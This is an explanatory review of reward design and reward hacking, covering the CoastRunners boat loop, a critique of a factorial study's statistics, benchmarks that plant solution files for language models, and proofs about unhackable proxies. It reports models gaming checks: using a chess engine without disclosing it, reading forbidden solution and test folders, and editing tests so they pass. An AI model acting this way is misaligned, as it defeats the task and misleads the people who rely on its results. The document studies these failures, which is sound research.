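# Designing reward functions: simplicity, alignment with the true objective and the risk of exploitation

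## Reward functions, true objectives and the advice under examination

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a learning system does. Engineers write reward functions for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The program, called the *agent*, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change to a new state, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its *policy*. An untrained policy may be no better than chance, and training changes it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

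Training usually aims to raise the *discounted return*, a total in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. At that rate, an agent that can have either this stream of rewards or a single immediate reward of 50 does better with the stream, even if its designer cared only about the single reward.

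The *true objective* is what the designer wants achieved. Sometimes a reward function can state it directly. For example, a chess program can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. More often the designer trains the agent on a substitute, called a *proxy reward*. One reason is that the true objective may be hard to measure. A company that recommends films would like its customers to be glad they watched them, but it only has records of what they clicked. Another reason is that a reward for the true objective may come too rarely to learn from. A robot arm rewarded only for reaching its target may try for a long time before it succeeds once, and until then every attempt earns the same reward. Designers often respond with *reward shaping*, which gives extra reward for progress along the way. DeepMind (2020) noted that this makes some objectives easier to learn.

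### The boat race

The best-known case of a proxy going wrong dates from 2016, when the AI company OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including the boat race CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal and had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

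This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. The loop earned more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally, so a better learning algorithm would have given the agent no reason to leave the lagoon. The fault was that the score ranked circling above finishing, the reverse of the true objective's ranking. A reward is *aligned* when it ranks behaviours as the true objective does, at least among the behaviours the agent can reach. That qualification matters because the same score might have passed for a good reward if the three targets had been too far apart for one circle.

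DeepMind later described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that had changed the best policy. OpenAI's original account was slightly different. The points were the game's own score, which OpenAI had adopted as the reward, and nobody had added them to help the agent learn. The boat's behaviour fits both descriptions, but the lesson depends on which is right. If the points were a shaping reward, the example would be a warning against intermediate rewards, whereas if they were a ready-made score, it would be a warning against what Clark and Amodei called "imperfect but easily measured proxies", whether those give reward often or seldom.

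The problem is no longer limited to games. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it a major issue in production systems and says it is extremely difficult to design a perfect training objective and filter out every hack.

### When a behaviour counts as a hack

Whether a behaviour is a hack depends on what the designer intended, and so on how clearly the designer stated it. The lagoon strategy would have been a clever solution if OpenAI had wanted the highest possible score. Instructions in ordinary language always leave something open. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which builds text games for studying the problem, leaves such a gap on purpose. In its version of the word game Wordle, the instructions do not forbid the agent to read other files on the computer, and the agent must work out whether it may.

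A small experiment shows that the wording of instructions can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's model Astra plays chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability". In all 20 games the model used a chess engine, a separate program that computes strong moves, and never disclosed this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in one of ten games and lost nine. Hoang concluded that researchers should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking a stated one.

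A reader, Brendan Long, objected that using such a system safely requires knowing *beforehand* that it will do what was intended. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the instructions and could see which ones worked. Hoang changed a prompt, not a reward function, and trained nothing, but Long's objection seems the more important point for reward design, because a designer must choose a reward function before seeing what behavior it produces.

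The same ambiguity affects measurement. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), one hack is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users for reasons other than the truth. A broad definition counts any such agreement, while a narrow one requires the model to sort users by level of trust and answer them differently. When the researchers switched to the narrow definition, the rate at which models spelled out the hack in their written reasoning dropped significantly. Any figure for how often agents hack their rewards therefore depends on how hacking is defined.

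### Simplicity and density

Much advice about rewards turns on the words "simple" and "dense", and writers use both in several senses.

A reward can be called simple because it has few terms, because a person can read it, or because a person can verify it. A neural network that scores a chatbot's answers with a single number provides a one-term reward that nobody can read. A written list of criteria is easy to read, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that satisfy the literal wording of such criteria and miss their meaning. For instance, a criterion of completeness can lead to long answers with little content. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) focuses on verification. It seeks structured rewards that give feedback in few places, because people can debug these more easily, and tries to balance this against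 how informative the reward is for the learner. In this sense a simple reward is almost by definition sparse, so advice to give more feedback is also advice to give up some simplicity.

The crudest of these measures, and the easiest to apply, counts a reward as complex if it has many weighted terms. But even a reward with one term can require several design decisions. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward of −1 at every step until a robot reaches its goal. To make it work, they also had to decide when an attempt ends. In their scheme, a robot that runs out of time moves to a new starting position, receives a penalty and continues the same attempt towards the same goal. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, a robot that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps receives 3 × (−120)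 − 25 = −385.

"Dense" is easier to misread, because it can refer to how often a signal arrives or to how many different intermediate conditions are rewarded. Suppose a cart must keep a pole balanced upright, and the pole falls after K steps. One designer gives a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so the return is (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). Another gives no reward until the pole falls and then −1, so the return is −γᴷ. Adding 1 to the second return and dividing by the constant 1 − γ gives the first, so the two rewards rank every policy identically. The +1 reward is denser only in how often it arrives. It rewards a single condition, that the pole is still up, and does not distinguish a pole that is nearly vertical from one about to topple.

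Vasan and colleagues make the point with three rewards for a jointed arm whose tip must reach a target:

- The *guiding* reward is +1 inside the target and, outside it, minus the distance to the target.
- The *contact* reward is +1 inside the target and 0 outside.
- The *minimum-time* reward is −1 at every step until the arm reaches the target and comes almost to rest.

Vasan and colleagues call the minimum-time reward an extreme form of *sparse* reward because its value never changes, so the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one only by the total. Counting how often a reward is non-zero would group it with the guiding reward, but of the three, only the guiding reward distinguishes between positions outside the target. In discussing exploitation, the relevant sense of "dense" is a reward for many intermediate states and actions, while a sparse reward is for a few outcomes. With language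 models, the corresponding choice is between an *outcome reward*, for the final answer only, and a *step-level reward*, for each step of the work.

### The four recommendations

Three researchers at Iowa State University put the advice into four short lines. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, drew them from an experiment that varied the density, alignment and complexity of rewards:

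1. "Prioritize alignment with true objectives over simplicity." If a short reward and a faithful one differ, the designer should take the faithful one.
2. "Use dense reward signals when possible to guide learning." The agent should get feedback on the way and not only at the end.
3. "Carefully evaluate complex reward functions for exploitation opportunities." Someone should look for loopholes before the agent does.
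4. "Consider interaction effects when combining design choices." An interaction effect is the amount by which the effect of one choice depends on another, as when dense feedback helps under an aligned reward and does less good, or even harm, under a misaligned one.

Each piece of advice sounds sensible alone, but following all of it at once is difficult, as the boat race shows. A reward of −1 per step until the boat crosses the finishing line has only one term, and it captures the wish for a quick finish better than the game's score did. Simplicity and alignment don't conflict here, although the advice to put one above the other suggests that they compete. But a boat that steers at random may never cross the line, and then the reward doesn't distinguish one attempt from another.

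So the designer adds points for checkpoints and penalties for collisions and for driving the wrong way. The reward is now denser, and it may be better aligned, since the designer presumably wanted a clean race as well as a fast one. It is also more complex, and somebody has to choose the weights. If the collision penalty is too small, the agent gains by ramming other boats; if it is too large, the safest policy may be to stay near the start. And if the boat earns points every time it crosses a checkpoint, the agent can again score by circling, as it did in the lagoon.

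The conflict is fairly general. True objectives tend to have many parts, so aligning a reward with them often means adding terms, and any added term can open a loophole. Dense feedback usually consists of added terms too, so a designer who follows the advice on density will tend to produce a reward that is suspect under the advice on complexity. *Potential-based shaping* is an important exception. It gives every state a score and rewards the agent for the (suitably discounted) change in that score, so an agent that moves towards a high-scoring state and then away again loses what it gained. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, so DeepMind limited its warning to other forms of shaping reward.

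Some researchers would resist the advice on reward density. Vasan and colleagues hold that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. They argue that guiding terms reflect the designer's preferred behaviour and can bias the solution the agent finds. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. The counterargument is that an agent that never reaches the goal doesn't learn what the designer wants either. How often each problem arises, and under which conditions, is an empirical question.

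The evidence is of several kinds. A factorial experiment, such as the one by Shihab and colleagues, varies several design choices together and can separate their effects, but only in the environments it includes and only as well as the researchers can recognise a hack. Mathematical proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, though a real task may not meet them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022), for example, establishes when raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Experiments on simulated agents, robots and language models show what training produces at the settings the researchers tried. These include *hyperparameters*, settings of the learning algorithm such as the learning rate, which engineers fix before training and which can favour one reward over another. Audits of published rewards and studies of designers at work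 document the mistakes people make, though not always the consequences. Incidents like the boat race show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

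## The factorial experiment behind the advice

Shihab and colleagues based their four recommendations on an experiment with 600 training runs. In five environments they designed, they varied the reward's density, complexity and alignment with the true objective, and measured *hacking frequency*, the share of episodes (attempts at the task) in which the agent hacked the reward. They first published the experiment in July 2025. A year later, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) reprinted the numbers in an appendix to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* and added a caveat about the numbers' size.

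### Factorial designs and Cohen's d

A factorial experiment tries every combination of the properties it varies. Here, density, alignment and complexity each had two levels, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, from a sparse, misaligned and simple reward to a dense, aligned and complex one. The researchers trained agents on all eight in each of the five environments. They repeated every case with 15 random seeds, which fix the chance events in a run, for a total of 8 × 5 × 15 = 600 runs.

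Half of these runs use an aligned reward and half a misaligned one, and each half contains the same mixture of dense and sparse, simple and complex rewards. The difference in hacking between the halves therefore estimates the effect of alignment. To estimate the effect of density, the researchers can compare the dense half of the same 600 runs with the sparse half. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter, calls this recycling the subjects and gives it as one reason factorial experiments are efficient. They also reveal interaction effects. A researcher who changed one property at a time from a fixed starting point would not see what complexity does to a reward that is also aligned.

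To express how large a difference is, Shihab and colleagues use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation s, a measure of how much individual results vary:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For alignment, the difference is 0.312 and d is 2.08, so s is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 2.08 means that a randomly chosen run with a misaligned reward has more hacking than a randomly chosen run with an aligned one about 93 times in 100. For complexity, where d is 0.67, the corresponding figure would be about 68 times in 100, and with no effect it would be 50.

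### The results

| Factor or pair of factors | Effect on hacking frequency | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | −0.312 | 2.08 | < 0.001 |
| Density | −0.187 | 1.24 | < 0.001 |
| Complexity | +0.094 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| Alignment with complexity | −0.089 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Alignment with density | −0.076 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Density with complexity | +0.052 | 0.31 | 0.089 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true effect were zero, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the interaction between density and complexity is not significant by that standard. Shihab and colleagues report that hacking rates are "31.2% lower" with high alignment. The arithmetic below treats such figures as percentage points, which is the natural reading of an effect of −0.312 on a frequency.

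The effects of complexity and density depend on whether the reward is aligned. A complex reward adds 0.094 to the hacking frequency, but the interaction of alignment with complexity is −0.089. With an aligned reward, complexity therefore adds only 0.094 − 0.089 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Alignment also increases the benefit of density, from 0.187 to 0.187 + 0.076 = 0.263.

The estimated effect of complexity on a misaligned reward depends on how the researchers coded the factors, which they do not state. Dummy coding represents the low level as 0 and the high level as 1. UCLA OARC's *How do I interpret the coefficients of an effect-coded variable* explains that each coefficient is then a deviation from a reference group, so 0.094 would be the effect of complexity on a reward that is misaligned and sparse. Effect coding uses levels of −1 and +1, which would make 0.094 an average over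 aligned and misaligned rewards. The effect for aligned rewards would then be 0.089 below that average, and the effect for misaligned rewards 0.089 above it, at 0.183. Duke Global Health Institute's *Dummy and Effect Coding in the Analysis of Factorial Designs* (2020) calls dummy coding perhaps the most common method but suggests effect coding for factorial designs, so neither can be safely assumed.

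The difference matters most for a designer who makes a sparse, simple reward denser by adding terms, and so changes density and complexity together:

| Change to the reward | Misaligned, dummy coding | Misaligned, effect coding | Aligned, dummy coding | Aligned, effect coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | +0.094 | +0.183 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Sparse to dense | −0.187 | −0.111 | −0.263 | −0.263 |
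| Both at once | −0.041 | +0.072 | −0.206 | −0.258 |

When the reward is aligned, adding dense terms cuts hacking by more than 20 points under either coding. When the reward is misaligned, adding them either cuts hacking by 4 points or raises it by 7, depending on the coding, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which is correct.

Even the figure of 0.005 depends on how the factors are coded and how an interaction is defined. Under dummy coding, it holds for a sparse reward. For a dense one, the interaction of density with complexity adds 0.052, so the drop from complexity is 0.057. CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding* warns that two definitions of an interaction are in wide use and that people rarely distinguish them. If the main effects are averages and −0.089 is the whole difference between the effects at high and low alignment, only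 half of it applies on each side of the average, and the drop from complexity is about 0.05 for an aligned reward and 0.14 for a misaligned one.

The researchers describe the alignment effect as a comparison of high-alignment with low-alignment conditions, which suggests an average, as in effect coding. But they also write that high alignment and dense rewards together reduce hacking by 7.6 percent *beyond* their individual effects. That is true under dummy coding for a change from having neither feature to having both, whereas under effect coding the interaction cancels out of that change.

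### From the numbers to the four recommendations

The advice to put alignment before simplicity follows from comparing a simple but misaligned reward with a complex but aligned one. The aligned reward is hacked much less often under either coding of the factors. Under dummy coding, its hacking frequency is lower by 0.312 − 0.094 + 0.089 = 0.307 if both rewards are sparse. Under effect coding, it is lower by an average of 0.312 − 0.094 = 0.218.

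Dense feedback reduces hacking at both levels of alignment, by 11 to 26 points, which supports the advice to use it where possible. Shihab and colleagues attribute the reduction to frequent feedback guiding agents towards the intended behaviour. Some experiments in simulators and on robots, however, suggest the opposite.

Of the three properties, only complexity raises hacking, which the researchers attribute to the additional opportunities for exploitation. This is why the advice is to examine complex rewards for loopholes. But if complexity adds almost no hacking once the reward is aligned, then the number of terms is a warning sign mainly when alignment is in doubt. That still covers most cases, because a designer can rarely be sure that a reward is aligned.

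The advice to consider interactions rests on the last three rows of the results. In the 2026 version, the researchers are more specific, writing that the benefits of alignment and density "compound synergistically". One could also conclude from the numbers, though the researchers don't, that dense feedback helps less under a misaligned reward, and perhaps not at all if it arrives as a collection of extra terms.

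### How far apart the levels were

All of this depends on what the researchers meant by a dense, aligned or complex reward, which neither version explains. Neither gives the reward function, number of terms, measure of alignment or hacking frequency for any of the eight combinations. The 2025 version names three custom environments (Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge), although the experiment used five. The 2026 version refers the reader to another appendix for descriptions of the environments, but that appendix describes rival detection methods.

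The researchers also don't name the learning algorithm, although in their broader survey of 15 environments the rate of hacking ranged from 17.8 percent with one algorithm to 26.4 percent with another. The 600 runs are too few to have tried several algorithms on every combination. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanied the later paper, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) answered that they had discussed hyperparameters, and pointed to a section that lists environments, algorithms and seeds but no hyperparameter values.

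The missing settings matter because the size of an effect depends on how far apart the factor's two levels are. Suppose the misaligned reward was almost unrelated to the true objective and the aligned one almost identical to it, while the complex reward had five terms and the simple one three. Alignment would then look far more important than complexity because the researchers changed it more. If the complex reward had 50 terms, complexity might look more important. The finding that alignment is the strongest predictor of hacking is therefore limited to the settings tested, and so is the comparison between alignment and simplicity in the first recommendation.

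It is also hard to change one property without changing the others. If a designer makes a sparse reward denser by rewarding real progress towards the goal, the new reward will usually be better aligned too, at least among the behaviours that an untrained agent can reach. If the extra feedback rewards something else, alignment falls. An experimenter has to hold alignment fixed while changing density, and readers would need to see the reward functions to judge whether Shihab and colleagues did this.

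The alignment effect is also partly true by definition. An agent cannot hack a reward that correctly ranks all the behaviours within its reach, so it would have been very surprising if alignment had made no difference. The effects of density and complexity, and how these change with alignment, are the informative results because they do not follow from definitions.

### How the detectors count hacks

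Shihab and colleagues give the accuracy of their automatic detectors for this experiment and mention no expert labels for its runs, so the hacking frequencies presumably come from the detectors. There are six, each designed for one category of hacking. Two of them compare proxy reward with true reward directly:

- The *specification gaming* detector takes the ratio of proxy reward to true performance and flags an episode if this diverges by more than a set threshold, 0.3, from the ratio in normal episodes.
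- The *proxy optimization* detector follows the correlation between proxy and true reward over windows of 50 time steps. It flags an episode if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the expected value.

The other four look for odd patterns in the reward, unusual sequences of actions, scores outside the normal range, and interference with the code that computes the reward.

A misaligned reward by definition diverges from the true objective, so a divergence detector may flag misaligned runs more often regardless of what the agent does. Akter and colleagues found such errors in their broader survey, where experts had labelled 2,156 episodes. They examined 50 false alarms by hand. In 18 percent of these, the agent was only performing badly, and the detector had flagged it because the correlation between proxy and true reward was low.

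The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The proxy optimization detector estimates the expected correlation from the early phase of training. If the researchers had it do this separately for each reward, a proxy that tracked the true objective poorly would start with a low correlation that had little room to fall by 0.5, and the detector would miss hacks in the runs where they are most likely.

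Reward density may also distort the count. The detector for odd reward patterns responds to sudden jumps, and a sparse reward is zero for most of an episode and then jumps. In the same sample, noisy but legitimate rewards set off this detector and caused 28 percent of the false alarms. A correlation over 50 time steps is also undefined when the reward doesn't change during those steps. Some of the advantage of dense rewards could therefore be due to how the detectors work.

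In the factorial experiment, 77.1 percent of the episodes the detectors flagged were hacks (precision), and the detectors caught 83.4 percent of all hacks (recall). For every 100 real hacks, they would catch about 83, miss 17 and raise 25 false alarms, flagging 108 episodes in total. This is close to the true number, so the detectors would be adequate for estimating an overall rate. Comparisons between conditions also depend on where the errors fall. If a third of all episodes were hacks, false alarms would make up about 8 percent of episodes. If all of these occurred with misaligned rewards, they would create a gap of some 16 points, about half of the reported alignment effect. This is an extreme case, and some effect of alignment would probably survive any correction, but the smaller effects of complexity and the interactions might not.

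Shihab and colleagues' survey included another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, in which they counted a hack when at least three of the six detectors agreed. They acknowledged that this was circular and treated the results as exploratory, but they expressed no such reservation about the factorial experiment.

### The p-values

The table of results also contains a statistical puzzle. When two groups of 300 independent runs differ by d standard deviations, the test statistic is

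t = d × √(300 × 300 / 600) ≈ 12.2 × d

For the interaction of density with complexity, d is 0.31, so t should be about 3.8 and the p-value about 0.0002, but the published p-value is 0.089. For complexity alone, d is 0.67, so t should be about 8.2 and the p-value far below one in a billion, but the p-value in the table is 0.003.

The choice of coding doesn't explain this. A blog post on statistics, *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020), points out that either coding gives the same two models, one with an interaction and one without, so the test between them is also the same. The definition of d could account for part of the gap. If the researchers divided the whole difference between two effects by the standard deviation, the t for the interaction halves to 1.9 and its p-value rises to about 0.06. But the complexity result is still inconsistent, because its p-value should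 be below 0.0001 even if 0.67 is the effect at a single setting of density and alignment, which the data estimate less precisely than an average.

More likely, the researchers did not treat the 600 runs as independent. Runs in the same environment are affected by the same features of it, and if complexity does much more harm in some environments than in others, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 600. The researchers may also have averaged over the environments before testing, which would leave 8 × 15 = 120 values. The p-values of the two interactions that involve density would then be about 0.09 and 0.02, almost exactly as published. But the p-values for complexity and for the interaction of alignment with complexity would be about 0.0004 and 0.006, while the table gives 0.003 and 0.012. Neither version names the test, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

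This is a greater problem for the interactions than for the effects of alignment and density, which are large and have p-values below 0.001. The finding that the harm from complexity nearly disappears depends on the interaction between alignment and complexity. The published p-value for that interaction is 0.012, which is moderate evidence for one of six effects tested together. With only five environments, a single unusual one could have produced much of the interaction.

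### Smaller effects elsewhere

In the 2026 version, Akter and colleagues call their effect sizes "unusually large" and explain that they designed the environments to maximize the contrast between conditions. They expect smaller effects in real deployments.

If the three properties have no three-way interaction, the table's estimates imply that hacking rates in the best and worst of the eight combinations differ by about 67 percentage points under dummy coding and 59 under effect coding. Agents in the worst combination must then have hacked in at least 59 percent of episodes. In the researchers' broader survey, experts found hacking in 21.3 percent of episodes.

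Akter and colleagues offer a more realistic guide, the d of 0.8 to 1.2 that they observed in three other simulations: a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot. These effects are still large by the usual convention, and they come from what the researchers describe as controlled testbeds, built to elicit a diversity of hacking behaviours. It's unclear which comparison the figures refer to, since the researchers don't report varying density, alignment or complexity in these simulations. They report hacking before and after countermeasures, but if the figures refer to that comparison, they are of little use for judging reward design.

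The recommendations about density and alignment could hold even if the effects were considerably smaller, but the one about complexity is less secure. Akter and colleagues tested how much their estimates depend on the definition of the true objective by changing the weights in its formula by 20 percent in either direction for the Atari games and simulated bodies in their survey. The estimated hacking frequency moved by up to 3.2 percent. An error of this size would be much larger than the half a percentage point that complexity adds to hacking frequency under an aligned reward.

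### Countermeasures

The same researchers tested several ways of reducing hacking. One of them, *multi-objective rewards*, cut hacking by 41.3 percent but lowered performance by 6.8 percent. They don't describe how they built these rewards, but a reward for several objectives presumably has more terms than a reward for one. This result could still be consistent with the finding that complexity increases hacking. The interaction effects suggest that if the extra terms capture parts of the true objective that the original reward left out, the improvement in alignment could outweigh the effect of the added complexity. The experiment on countermeasures cannot confirm this because it did not measure alignment separately.

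Three other techniques reduced hacking by between 28.1 percent (constraints on behaviour) and 47.8 percent (adversarial training). A combined approach reduced it by 54.6 percent and lowered performance by 9.1 percent. If all four techniques had worked independently, combining them would have removed about 85 percent of hacks, so they seem largely to prevent the same ones.

The improvement was larger in the three simulated applications, where hacking fell from 11.6–18.7 percent of episodes to 2.9–4.2 percent, a reduction of at least 64 percent. But Shihab and colleagues expected worse results in practice, where conditions change, false alarms cost money and agents may learn to evade the detectors. They suggested that safety-critical applications might have to accept a reduction in hacking of only 30 to 40 percent to avoid losing performance.

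### Environments in which hacks can be verified

Several research groups have since looked for ways to count hacks without relying on detectors that can make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* proposes planting the loopholes in advance. The researchers wrap an existing environment in a software layer that adds a few specific opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution file or a bug in a game's rules. Every action passes through this layer, which records whether the agent has used any of these loopholes. The record doesn't depend on how far the proxy diverges from the true objective, so it avoids the circularity that affects the alignment effect.

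The researchers tested twelve language models on 21 text games. The hack rate averaged 17.2 percent, but ranged from 3.8 percent for rewriting an opponent's instructions to 34.8 percent for exploiting a bug. A hacking frequency that pools different kinds of hack, as in the factorial experiment, can therefore depend heavily on which hacks the environment allows.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 programming tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests into a folder called "admin" and logged every access to these files. Five models attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs in total. With no warning, gpt-5.6-sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of its runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 percent, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced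 it to zero. Gemini-3.1-pro was an exception, because the general request raised its rate from 47.7 to 59.8 percent. It still opened the files in 16.3 percent of runs when the instructions explicitly forbade it to read the folder.

Every flag corresponds to a real access, but the system detects only the planted hacks, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound. A flag also doesn't show what the model intended. In one run without a warning, claude-opus-5 read the tests and used them to match the reference solution, then said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The log records this as a hack, though many people would judge it differently from a concealed one.

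Different tests of hacking also give conflicting results. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. Each model hacked in at least 78 percent of cases on the first and at most 2 percent on the second. Of the four, glm-5.2 hacked most often on the programming tasks but least often on the first benchmark. A finding about how reward design affects hacking may therefore not hold when hacking is measured differently.

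These benchmarks test already-trained models, so they cannot show how a reward function changes behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers withhold from training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A hack is a run with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The computer calculates both rewards exactly, so counting hacks requires no threshold or human judge. A researcher could vary the density or complexity of the training reward in such an environment and count the resulting hacks, although Khalifa and colleagues did not do so.

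The researchers varied the model and its earlier training. Of eight models trained directly on the proxy reward, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though they could have used the same loophole. Several of those six learned to hack when the researchers first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a hacking rate of 96.3 percent. The reward function was the same throughout, so none of these differences came from its density, alignment or complexity.

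## What can be proved about leaving things out of a reward

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, some models exploited a loophole that others did not under the same reward. Mathematical proofs avoid this dependence on the learner by establishing whether a reward *could* produce behavior that conflicts with the true objective, whatever algorithm trains the agent. Several proofs cover the most common way to simplify a reward, which is to leave out part of the true objective.

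Suppose the true reward for a cleaning robot is the dust it collects minus 5 for every vase it breaks. The designer wants a simple reward and counts only the dust. Three policies are of interest:

| Policy | Dust | Vases broken | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the robot can follow only A or C, the proxy is safe because the proxy and the true reward both rank A above C. Once the robot can also follow B, the same proxy fails because it ranks B above A, although B is worth 3 less under the true reward.

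### Unhackable proxies and simplifications

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also published with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking") turned this into a definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank any two of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties don't count as disagreement. B and C have the same true value, so the proxy's preference for B doesn't make it hackable on those two policies.

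A *simplification* meets a stricter standard. It never reverses a preference, keeps every tie and adds at least one new tie. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 per room is a simplification, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the third room is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2.5) above cleaning the third alone.

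Omitting rooms works similarly. If all three rooms are worth 1, the designer can safely leave one out of the reward but not two. With two left out, the robot would prefer cleaning the one remaining room to cleaning both of the others. Roughly, an omission is safe when the omitted parts together matter no more than any single part that remains.

An unhackable proxy does not necessarily produce good behaviour. A reward that is always zero is unhackable, because it never scores a worse policy above a better one. In the dust example, a penalty of 2 per vase gives A and B the same proxy reward of 8. This proxy is unhackable on the three policies, but it does not train the agent to choose A over B. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with language models, where a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same score.

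### The theorem for all policies

The main theorem covers agents that can follow any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that chooses each action with some probability. For such an agent, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case. An unhackable proxy can therefore multiply the true reward by a positive number or add potential-based shaping, but it cannot usefully change the ranking of policies.

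The reason is that returns are linear in *visit counts*. For each state and action, the visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy becomes a point in a space of visit counts, and all points with the same return lie on a flat surface. The proof has three steps:

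1. Take two policies with equal true returns. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely also has two policies very close together whose visit counts differ in the same direction.
2. Through one of these nearby policies, draw the surface of equal true return and the surface of equal proxy return. If the surfaces cross, some policy close by has a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must therefore coincide.
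3. The two nearby policies lie on this shared surface, so the proxy also ties them. By linearity, it ties the original two as well. The same argument works with the rewards exchanged, so both rewards have the same ties. As they never rank a pair in opposite orders, their rankings are identical.

As an example of the second step, suppose the dust robot collects 8 units of dust and breaks 0.2 vases on average, for a true return of 7. A slightly hastier policy collects 8.1 units and breaks 0.24 vases, which raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return to 6.9.

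The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Skalse and colleagues showed that it covers the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, because such a set leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing gradients, the directions in which the two returns rise fastest. This argument doesn't need linearity, so it also covers agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment.

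### Finite sets of policies

The result is more permissive if the agent has only a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. A preference can reverse only by passing through a tie, so stopping at the first tie gives a different ranking without any reversals.

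*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small error in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This rules out any set of only two policies. With only A and C, a reward can agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, and none of these gives the partner reward that the theorem guarantees.

For A, B and C, any penalty of at least 2 per vase is unhackable, so the designer doesn't need to know that the right figure is 5. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. The designer's own shortened reward may not be safe, and checking whether it is requires knowing which policies the agent might find. Many learning algorithms also use stochastic policies during training, and the stricter theorem applies to those.

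### When optimising an incomplete reward does harm

A hackable proxy may still lead to a good result, since training might never reach the policies it misranks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the result must eventually be bad in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the proxy includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

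If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

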